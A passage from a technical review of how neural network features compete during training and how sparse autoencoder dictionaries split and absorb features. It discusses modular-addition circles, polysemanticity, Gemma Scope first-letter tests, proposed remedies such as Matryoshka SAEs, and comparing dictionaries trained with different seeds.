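I doubt that dimensions are scarce in the standard setup. Each circle lies in a plane, so all 29 would fit at right angles in 58 dimensions, and the embedding has 128. Weight decay seems to matter more. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise to unseen pairs. As weight decay increased, the number of circles gradually fell. After about 1,000 steps, the gradient from the task was close to zero, and weight decay drove most of the remaining change in the signals. This looks like a limit on the total size of the weights, which differs from the capacity constraint $C_i$ in the toy models.

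When Ding and colleagues froze the random embeddings and trained only the MLP, the test loss was sharply lower once the embedding had more than 59 dimensions. Reading a perfect circle out of a fixed embedding means solving $2p$ linear equations with $2d$ unknowns, where $d$ is the embedding size. Once $d$ reaches $p$, a suitable linear readout can recover any of the circles exactly from a random embedding.

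### From predators and prey to a linear system

Ding and colleagues wanted equations for how the circles affect one another, and started from ecology. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe a population of prey $x$ and a population of predators $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y .$$

On their own, the prey multiply and the predators die out. The product $xy$ represents encounters between them, which reduce the number of prey and increase the number of predators. A version for many species has a product term for every pair. With 29 frequencies in place of species, each equation has 464 coefficients.

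This version fitted the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but it had too many free coefficients. When Ding and colleagues used it to compute a whole trajectory, the errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable. They dropped the products and kept a linear system,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j + b_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the signal of frequency $i$. This reproduced the first 1,000 steps well, even when the fitting method forced most of the coefficients to zero. Some pairs of circles had positive coefficients, which the paper describes as collaboration, and others had negative ones.

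This step loses much of the ecological analogy. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a species at zero stays at zero because every term in its equation contains its own population, whereas a circle at zero in the linear system can grow again. This is consistent with the revived circles, but the linear equations also allow a signal to become negative, which is impossible because the signal is a squared length.

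A bigger problem is that a stable linear system settles at the same point wherever it starts. If one such system governed all of training, a head start could not determine which circles survive. It can in models with product terms. In Lotka–Volterra models of two strongly competing species, for example, the one with a large enough head start drives out the other. Ding and colleagues fitted the coefficients to individual runs, so the coefficients could hide any effect of the starting point on the outcome. They also point out that theory already predicts roughly linear dynamics in very wide networks. I'd therefore treat the linear system as a compact description of early training that doesn't explain which circles survive.

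### Circles also work together

Surviving circles also depend on one another. Ding and colleagues removed all but a few frequencies from the embedding and measured the loss. The network could not do the task with one circle left, still had considerable loss with two, and had close to zero loss with three.

Three circles is not a strict minimum, however. A known algorithm for modular addition needs only one, so Ding and colleagues tried to force networks to use fewer by removing frequencies before training. A network that started with only the strongest frequency regrew others and ended with four circles. One that started with the two strongest reached a loss of about $10^{-7}$ using just those two. Networks that started with two random frequencies ended with at least three circles.

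He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why several frequencies help. They studied a network with a modulus of 23 and a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, each of which ended up tuned to one frequency. When the inputs are $x$ and $y$, a neuron of frequency $k$ adds to the score of each answer $j$ a term proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\big(\pi k(x-y)/p\big)\,\big[\cos\!\big(2\pi k(x+y-j)/p\big) + \text{noise}\big].$$

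The cosine in the brackets peaks at the correct answer. The noise depends on the neuron's phase (how far its wave is shifted), so it largely cancels across neurons of the same frequency with different phases. The squared cosine in front is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, and the network needs neurons of other frequencies for those pairs. He and colleagues compared constructed networks with 128 neurons each and the same weight scale. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and about $10^{-14}$ with all eleven.

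All eleven frequencies were present in their trained network, whereas most of the 29 disappeared in Ding and colleagues' networks. The two setups differ in architecture, width and weight decay, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible.

### A race without interaction

In the network of He and colleagues, the selection happens inside each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights mix all eleven frequencies, and one comes to dominate. Let $u$ be the size of a given frequency in the neuron's input weights, $v$ its size in the output weights, and $D$ the mismatch between their phases. While the weights are small, and for neurons that square their input,

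$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx 2p\,uv\cos D, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} \approx p\,u^2\cos D ,$$

and $D$ moves towards zero. A frequency grows faster when it is already large and when its phases are already aligned. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch wins.

No other frequency appears in these equations. Suppose two frequencies are both aligned, with $u = \sqrt2\,v$. Then $du/dt = \sqrt2\,p\,u^2$, which gives

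$$u(t) = \frac{u_0}{1-\sqrt2\,p\,u_0 t} .$$

If one frequency starts with a magnitude of 1.1 and another with 1, in some very small unit, the second has reached only 10 by the time the first reaches 110. The first started 10% larger and is now 11 times as large, although neither frequency slowed the other down.

He and colleagues describe the frequencies within a neuron as competing, but they grow largely independently, and the faster ones do not remove the slower ones. In runs with held-out test data, all the frequencies in a neuron kept growing at different rates while the network memorised its training examples, and weight decay later pruned the slower ones. The pattern is a little less clean with ReLU neurons, because small amounts of the dominant frequency leak into its multiples.

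If features grow this way, strengthening one won't by itself weaken another. One feature can displace another only if something links them, such as a shared limit on the weights or a shared error to reduce.

### Competing for the remaining error

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe a link through the error. Their theory covers two-layer networks that start with very small weights. The loss of such networks stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. During a flat period most neurons are dormant, meaning that they are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron $i$ turns towards directions that increase its utility,

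$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\, r(x)\rangle\big], \qquad r(x) = y(x) - f(x) .$$

Here $f_i$ is the neuron's output, $y$ is the target, and $f$ is the output of the neurons that are already active. The utility is therefore high when the neuron's output matches the remaining error of the active neurons.

The dormant neurons don't affect one another. The first to grow past a threshold becomes active, and all the active neurons then adjust together to lower the loss, which changes the remaining error. Once the network has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, so the loss would not fall further if another dormant neuron learned it too.

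Kunin and colleagues applied this to a form of modular addition in which the data favour some frequencies. The vectors that encoded the numbers contained three frequencies with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. A frequency's maximum utility grows as the cube of its coefficient, so the frequency with coefficient 5 offers an eighth as much as the one with 10. With this input, unlike in the study by Ding and colleagues, the data determine the order, and the starting weights mainly affect which neurons learn each frequency.

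Tian found a similar change in a single-hidden-layer network. The neurons first learn features independently. Later, neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and the gradient shifts towards features the network has not yet learned.

One round of competition between features can also affect the next. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and each coefficient is a product of trained weights. Coefficients that stay inactive in one round still change, and they start the next round from their new values. Each newly learned feature also affects how fast the other coefficients change.

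The same mechanism can suppress a feature even when the network has ample room for it. Researchers call this gradient starvation, which *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) summarises as learning one predictive feature inhibiting the learning of another. If two features of an image both predict its label and the network learns the easier one first, little error remains to train the other. Later data in which only the second feature predicts the label would bring the error back, and the network could then start to learn that feature. So a feature's absence at one checkpoint doesn't show that the network had no room for it.

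### Two features on one neuron by chance

A neuron can also end up representing several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, consider $n$ features and $m$ neurons, with $m \ge n$. At random initialization, each feature is by chance most correlated with one neuron. If training amplifies that correlation, the neuron ends up representing the feature.

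Two given features have the same best neuron with probability $1/m$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m} .$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons this is $4950/1000$, or about 5. To bring it below one, the network would need about 5,000 neurons.

The argument needs a reason why each feature should settle on one neuron instead of spreading over many. Lecomte and colleagues used a network similar to the storage networks of Elhage and colleagues, and added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the absolute size of the weights. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. Leaving out interference and constant factors, every nonzero weight changes at the rate

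$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda .$$

The first term pushes large weights up faster than small ones, while the penalty pulls all of them down equally. Weights above $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ grow and weights below it shrink. As the feature concentrates on fewer neurons, $\lVert W_i\rVert$ gets closer to 1 and this threshold rises, until only one neuron represents the feature. The process takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$.

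Whether two features can stay on the same neuron depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs are the same, each feature falsely triggers the other, and this interference pushes the weaker one off. If the signs are opposite, both features stay, like the opposite pairs described earlier. About half of all collisions involve opposite signs, which gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in the example. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the counts roughly followed this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest.

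The most important of readers' objections to the post was that every training input contained exactly one feature, so sharing a neuron never did any harm. One reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features also appeared together often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that somebody should test the prediction. By the earlier calculation for two features on one line, sharing would cause an expected squared error of only 0.0002 if each feature were active on 1% of inputs. Using a spare neuron would avoid this error, but a new weight would have to grow there despite the penalty. For rare enough features, the penalty might well prevent that.

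The same reader asked why the penalty was necessary. Lecomte and colleagues answered that without it one could rotate the hidden layer freely, so it would make little sense to ask what any one neuron represents. Another limitation is that the hidden neurons are linear. A neuron with a ReLU can't output negative values, so two features couldn't share it in quite this way.

Shi and colleagues conclude that later work by Lecomte's group established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. They add that noise can preserve a chance pairing in the same way a penalty does. In either case, the pairing comes from the random seed and is not evidence of how the two features are related, so it is a poor predictor of which features would compete if training continued.

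### Learning in parallel

Superposition itself may change the order in which a network learns its features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained networks on 1,024 features, where feature $i$ appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$. The network has to multiply each feature by a fixed target $s_i^*$, proportional to $i^{-b}$. Without superposition, each feature has its own weight, which grows as

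$$s_i(t) = s_i^*\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big), \qquad \lambda_i \propto i^{-a} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Common features come first and rare ones much later, like a wave moving down the list. In one run, the network had learned about 400 of the features by time 1,000 (measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate). In the middle of training, the total loss falls as $t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}$. For $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$ the exponent is only about 0.09, so halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times as long as the training so far.

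To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions along fixed random directions. The network learned a matrix in the smaller space, and a ReLU with a trained bias cleaned up the output. The errors on all the features now fell together. The loss fell roughly as $1/t$ whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, so doubling the training time roughly halved it. They attribute this to the random directions mixing common and rare features in every dimension, so that all the weights receive signal from both.

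The comparison is confounded because the networks without superposition had no ReLU or bias. A separate analysis without the ReLU supports the idea that random mixing evens out the learning rates, but it doesn't produce the $1/t$ law, which Chen and colleagues can't yet explain. The advantage is also temporary. The compressed network's loss eventually plateaus at a level roughly proportional to $\text{width}^{-1.3}$, while the full-width network can reach zero loss. When Chen and colleagues also trained the directions, the exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08, but they checked only one setting of $a$ and $b$.

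I think features compete mainly in the parallel case, not the sequential one. Without superposition, where features are learned in sequence, the equation for $s_i$ doesn't contain any other feature. Rare features are learned late only because they rarely provide a gradient, and they would be learned just as late if the common ones did not exist. With superposition, features share weights, so they can interfere with each other even while all their errors are falling. The conflict becomes clear at the plateau, where there are too few dimensions to reproduce every feature accurately, and the network can reduce the error on some only by increasing it on others.

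The order in which features appear is weak evidence about whether they compete. In the main experiments, the directions were fixed, so no feature could lose its direction to another. A more direct test is to strengthen one feature and measure the effect on the others, as Elhage and colleagues did with the pentagon. Ding and colleagues strengthened individual circles but reported only whether those circles survived.

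## Feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, and only a few can be active on any input, so properties of the input compete for latents much as features compete for dimensions in the language model. But the language model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains. If a small autoencoder has one latent for punctuation marks and a larger one, trained on the same activations, has separate latents for commas and full stops, the difference can't come from the language model.

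### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary cover the same inputs as one general latent in a small dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in which one latent fires on words that begin with a lower-case L and another on words that begin with a capital L. Both labels are accurate, so this split does little harm. Splitting matters more if the model itself uses the general feature, because the larger dictionary then has no latent for it.

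Feature absorption occurs within a single dictionary. A general latent fires on most of the inputs it should, but does not fire on some. On those inputs, a more specific latent fires instead, and its decoder direction adds the general feature's direction to the reconstruction. If no other latent supplied that direction, the general latent's failure to fire would cause an ordinary reconstruction error.

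Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. They found that a latent can stop firing on some of its examples as the dictionary grows. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. They also cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent something new. The rest cover much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

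Absorption is most severe when features form a hierarchy, in which a child feature never appears without its parent. For example, the child feature "short" never appears without the parent feature "starts with S". A dictionary can also merge independent features that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single latent for red triangles, an effect Bussmann and colleagues call composition.

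### The first-letter test

To measure absorption, researchers need to know when a general latent should fire. Chanin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) chose a property with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. Their prompts list a few words with their first letters, then end with a new word whose first letter the model has to give. They trained linear probes for the letters on residual-stream activations at the new word, using 80% of the words, and tested the probes on the rest. They then looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

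The latent chosen for each letter was the one whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. None of the dictionaries matched the probes' accuracy. The type of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active per token. In dictionaries with a low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and the reverse was true in dictionaries with a high L0.

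Splitting could explain some of the misses, so Chanin and colleagues looked for split latents with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to $k$ latents. They raised $k$ one step at a time and counted another split whenever the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08 to F1 and later ones less than 0.01. For N, the second latent added almost nothing. Sparser dictionaries had more splits.

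They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the split latents were silent. For each word they estimated, by ablation, how much every latent contributed to the score of the correct letter relative to the other letters. They counted the word as absorbed if the most influential latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is

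$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

In the clearest example, latent 6510 in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from its decoder and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

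They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also reports more absorption at low L0. *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a related score.

The measured absorption rates are probably too low. The criterion misses words on which the general latent fires weakly, and words on which several specific latents share its role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the word no longer changes the answer, even if absorption still occurs.

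### What the dictionary saves by merging

Suppose a parent feature and its child have orthogonal unit directions $w_P$ and $w_C$. An input with only the parent gives $h = w_P$, and an input with both gives $h = w_P + w_C$. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs the second input with two activations of 1, which add 2 to the L1 penalty.

If we replace the child's decoder direction with the merged direction $(w_P + w_C)/\sqrt2$, which also has length 1, a single activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ reconstructs the same input exactly and the parent latent stays inactive. For inputs with only the parent, the sparsity penalty is 1 unit in either dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstruct equally well, but the merged one reduces the penalty by 0.59 units whenever the child is present.

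Training can reach this solution gradually. Let the child's decoder direction be proportional to $w_C + \delta w_P$, where $\delta$ is the share of the parent that it has taken over. The L1 penalty on an input with both features is then

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues it falls to 1, because they let the merged decoder direction grow to length $\sqrt2$. Fixing the length at 1 makes the saving smaller but leaves the incentive in place. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is $-1$, so even a dictionary that starts with exactly the right directions lowers its loss by beginning to absorb.

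Wider dictionaries probably absorb more because a child feature needs its own latent to take over the parent's role, and a narrow dictionary has few latents for individual words. A TopK dictionary has no L1 penalty, but it limits the number of active latents, so merging frees one for something else. Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in a TopK dictionary.

The simplest experiment trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features appeared independently, each got its own accurate latent. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder showed absorption, in which the dependent feature's latent represented both features and the other feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present. Superposition can't have been the cause, because the features' directions didn't overlap and the space had plenty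 of room for them.

Absorption can also be partial. A merged latent fixes the ratio between parent and child, so it reconstructs poorly when their strengths vary independently. In a version of the experiment that varied the parent's strength, the parent latent still fired alongside the child as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 at parent strength 1 and zero at strength 0.75. In another version, where the child sometimes appeared without the parent, the parent latent's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 when the child was present.

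### What happens to the parent's label

After full absorption, a latent labelled "starts with S" detects words that start with S, except "short". Its decoder direction can still be exactly right, so the label can be correct about which direction carries the property even though it is wrong about when the latent fires. The label is only partly right about the latent's causal effect, because ablating the latent doesn't affect "short". The label on the latent for "short" is also incomplete, because it doesn't mention that this latent supplies the first letter.

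The gap is hard to notice because researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and these don't include the inputs where it should have fired but didn't. A monitor for deceptive behaviour built on one latent could work on every example its designers examined and still miss a whole category of deception.

Absorption may also make interventions uneven. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for a different letter. With the best dictionaries in layers 7 to 9, these edits changed the answer substantially on average, but they succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though latents can fail to steer a model for other reasons.

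### A failure of training, or its goal

The saving from merging suggests that the loss rewards absorption. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) instead attribute absorption to training getting stuck before it reaches the best solution.

Their main loss contains only the reconstruction error, and the activation function enforces sparsity. They show that, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, an approximation of this loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and vice versa. Training can therefore reach a partial minimum, where changing the encoder or decoder alone doesn't reduce the loss, although a better solution exists. In their simplest example, one latent responds to two unrelated features and a second latent never fires. The gradient there is zero, even though the loss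 is 1 and could be 0.

They then prove that hierarchies create absorbed patterns of this kind. If one latent can fire for all breeds of dog, there is also an encoder in which a separate latent fires for one breed and the dog latent fires only for the rest. However, the theorem doesn't explain why training would end at the absorbed dog latent rather than the intact one. The breeds are the features in the theorem, so a latent that fires for all of them is already polysemantic by the paper's definition. The intact dog latent therefore corresponds to a partial minimum, just as the absorbed one does.

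*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives absorption from the properties of an optimal dictionary, assuming an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1. For a pair of latents, the second one's activation is rescaled by subtracting its mean and then dividing by that mean, so that it equals $-1$ when the latent is off. At an optimum, the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of values that this rescaled activation takes while the first latent is off.

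Rare, independent features meet this condition at any angle, because the second latent varies widely while the first is off. A "labrador" latent that fires only when a "dog" latent does can't meet it. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its only value is $-1$ and the cosine has to be 1, which would require the two latents to have identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only while another latent is active.

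Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with latents for the separate breeds, which don't fire together. In absorption, the "dog" latent remains but fires only for breeds that don't have their own latent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category. In this theory, splitting has no natural end, because whenever an input activates two latents, a new latent aligned with that input could reconstruct it at a lower penalty. A wide enough dictionary can therefore reach the optimum with one latent per data point.

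Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same dictionary violated the condition when applied to other layers, to French and German text, or to code, and these violations tended to involve hierarchies. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

The two accounts make different predictions about better optimisation. It should reduce absorption if dictionaries absorb because they get stuck in training, but complete it if the loss rewards absorption. The increase in absorption with sparsity and the slope of $-1$ calculated above both favour Dorrell's account. The slope implies that a dictionary with the right directions would drift away from them. Tang and colleagues do show that training gets stuck, because restarting latents that never fired lowered the final loss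 of a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, but that experiment did not measure absorption. Getting stuck could matter more for a TopK dictionary with enough active latents to represent parent and child separately, because merging them would then have no benefit.

Trained dictionaries can also end up far from either prediction. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features in parent-child pairs. About eight features were active at once in the data without pairs, which makes this a harder problem than the four-feature experiment. Theory for two features predicts that the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the merged direction. None of the trained dictionaries contained a merged latent by a strict definition, and none recovered all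 the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but used 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features. Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result. A proof about the best dictionary is therefore only indirect evidence about the dictionary that training produces.

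### A phase boundary for the reverse case

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when absorption becomes worthwhile, but they mean something else by the word. In their model each child has the direction $w_P + \rho\, r_i$, where $r_i$ is a direction of its own and $\rho$ sets how much it differs from its siblings. When $k$ children are active, the dictionary can represent them with $k$ child latents or with a single parent latent. Every active latent costs $\lambda$. The child latents reconstruct the input exactly at a total cost of $\lambda k$. The parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the differences between the children, which adds an error of $\rho^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when

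$$\lambda > \frac{\rho^2 k}{k-1} .$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four.

In this model a shared parent direction replaces the children, whereas in the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, a child's latent takes over from the parent's. The formula doesn't apply to the word "short", where only one child is active, because the boundary becomes infinite as $k$ approaches 1. Each child latent in the model already contains the parent's direction, like the merged latent in the earlier calculation. The coding that Zhang and colleagues contrast with absorption is close to what others call complete splitting. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict absorption in the sense of Chanin and colleagues.

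The evidence for the boundary is also mixed. It agreed with all 30 synthetic settings, but those tests compared the two codings directly, without training a dictionary. Trained TopK dictionaries matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160m dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 instead of the required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a new measure on one set of word families and tested it, without further changes, on another set, where it gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. These later results support a link between a word family's structure and the dictionary's decoder directions, but they don't show that parent latents develop gaps.

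### Latents spent on curved features

A feature can also split into many latents even if it has no child features. If the model represents days of the week around a circle of radius 1, a dictionary can reconstruct every point with four latents in two opposite pairs. A point midway between two neighboring latents needs both, and their activations add up to 1.41. The largest total is 1.08 with eight evenly spaced latents and 1.01 with 24. Each extra latent slightly lowers the penalty on total activation, so training favors covering the circle with narrow detectors.

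Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask what this costs other features. (A manifold here is a curve or surface on which the values of one feature lie.) If feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the dictionary's problem is

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

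where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. This has the same form as the division of capacity in toy networks, with whole latents as the resource. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, $N$ latents would go to the $N$ most frequent ones.

Suppose the loss on a curved feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding latents to common curved features reduces the loss more than representing rare features does, and the number of features represented grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would represent only five times as many features. In one simulation,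 where the most frequent feature was curved and all the others were simple, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the curved one.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the feature's strength also varied, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the benefit of adding latents levelled off at about two per dimension. They regard this as the more realistic case and the best argument against the problem. Their estimate of $\alpha$ is questionable. They infer a value of 0.5 to 0.7 from two Gemma Scope dictionaries, in which the firing frequencies of latents fell with rank as powers of −0.57 and −0.74. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements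 would make $\alpha$ negative.

Later work did find scattered latents on curved features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation from one value towards the next changed the model's output smoothly, so the arrangement is part of the model itself. A dictionary can represent such a curve with a small group of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. The dictionaries in the study mixed the two and contained redundant latents. Latents can cover the same curve in many equally good ways, which may be one reason why repeated training runs produce different latents. The redundancy is consistent with the risk described by the allocation model, but it doesn't measure how many rare features have no latent.

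### Remedies and their costs

Since changing the width or sparsity of a dictionary doesn't eliminate absorption, most remedies change the way it is trained. The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Its loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \Big\lVert h - c - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

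Here $\mathcal M$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and $c$ is the decoder's constant term. Suppose that the smallest dictionary includes the parent latent but not the child's. On an input with both features, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Silencing the parent latent still reduces the L1 penalty by $0.59\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, but now adds 1 to the error, so full absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. Weakening the parent latent slightly would still lower the loss, and the method doesn't prevent absorption between a parent and child in the same group.

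On a synthetic tree of features, a standard SAE's latent for a parent feature switched off whenever a child feature appeared, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent stayed on. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active per token on average, the Matryoshka SAE had a much lower absorption rate and less overlap between its decoder directions. It also did better on tests of detecting and erasing concepts, but it left slightly more of the activations' variance unexplained.

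Nesting also makes training slower. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured training steps about 1.25 times as long for a nested TopK dictionary, with less overhead for larger models. Nesting didn't improve recovery of known directions in a synthetic benchmark by Tang and colleagues, where the Matryoshka SAE found 83.7% and an ordinary TopK dictionary found 84.9%.

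Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that keeps some latents close to directions the researcher already knows. On the same benchmark, it raised the TopK dictionary's recovery of the other features to 87.6%. For image embeddings, where the true features are unknown, they used the average embedding of each image class as a stand-in, and recovery rose from zero to 24%. Anchoring this way requires labelled examples, and the researcher has to decide in advance which features to assign a latent.

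Other methods target the hierarchy in different ways:

- *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of co-occurrence in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.
- *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an encoder that picks latents one at a time, each to match what the earlier ones left unexplained.
- *C2R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistent use of latents across a batch of inputs. Rare letters could have slipped past such a penalty, but absorption rates for Q, J and X stayed below 0.1, comparable to or lower than those for common letters such as S and C.

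### Could the model itself merge parent and child?

A model could in principle do what the dictionary does, as Elhage and colleagues found in the toy networks with the least room for their features, when those features occurred together. But a gap in a latent's activations is poor evidence that the model does this, because the sparsity term in the SAE's loss is enough to produce the gap. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

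The absorption rate can't detect a merger of features in the model itself, because it counts only words that the linear probe classifies correctly, and the parent feature is still readable on those words. If the model stopped representing "starts with S" separately for "short", the probe would probably misclassify the word. The word would then drop out of the calculation, and the absorption rate could even fall.

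For "short", the evidence suggests that the model represents the first letter separately from the word itself. The activation contains the same S direction that the probe finds in other words, and the ablation results suggest that the model uses that direction to answer. A stricter test would train the probe without any variant of "short", since capitalised copies or copies without a leading space could otherwise help it recognise the word itself.

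If the model had merged the features, a linear probe for the first letter would fail on "short" even though the model still spelled the word correctly. Removing the S direction learned from other words would leave the model's answer unchanged, while removing the direction specific to "short" would disrupt it. The result would also have to hold with nonlinear probes, because the model might still represent the first letter separately in a form that a linear probe can't read. Dictionaries of different widths and a Matryoshka SAE can provide another check, because a gap that disappears when the dictionary changes is caused by the dictionary rather than the model.

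## How much of a dictionary is found again when training is repeated

Repeating a dictionary's training with another seed, which changes its random starting weights, can also change its latents, even when its size, its training data and the language model stay the same. Comparing two checkpoints therefore requires a baseline from dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds. Suppose two dictionaries for an early checkpoint share only 60% of their latents. Then 40% of the latents would have no counterpart in a dictionary for a late checkpoint even if the model hadn't changed, so finding 45% without a counterpart would not show a large change in the model.

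### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first have to pair up their latents. The simplest way is to pair each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Two latents can then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

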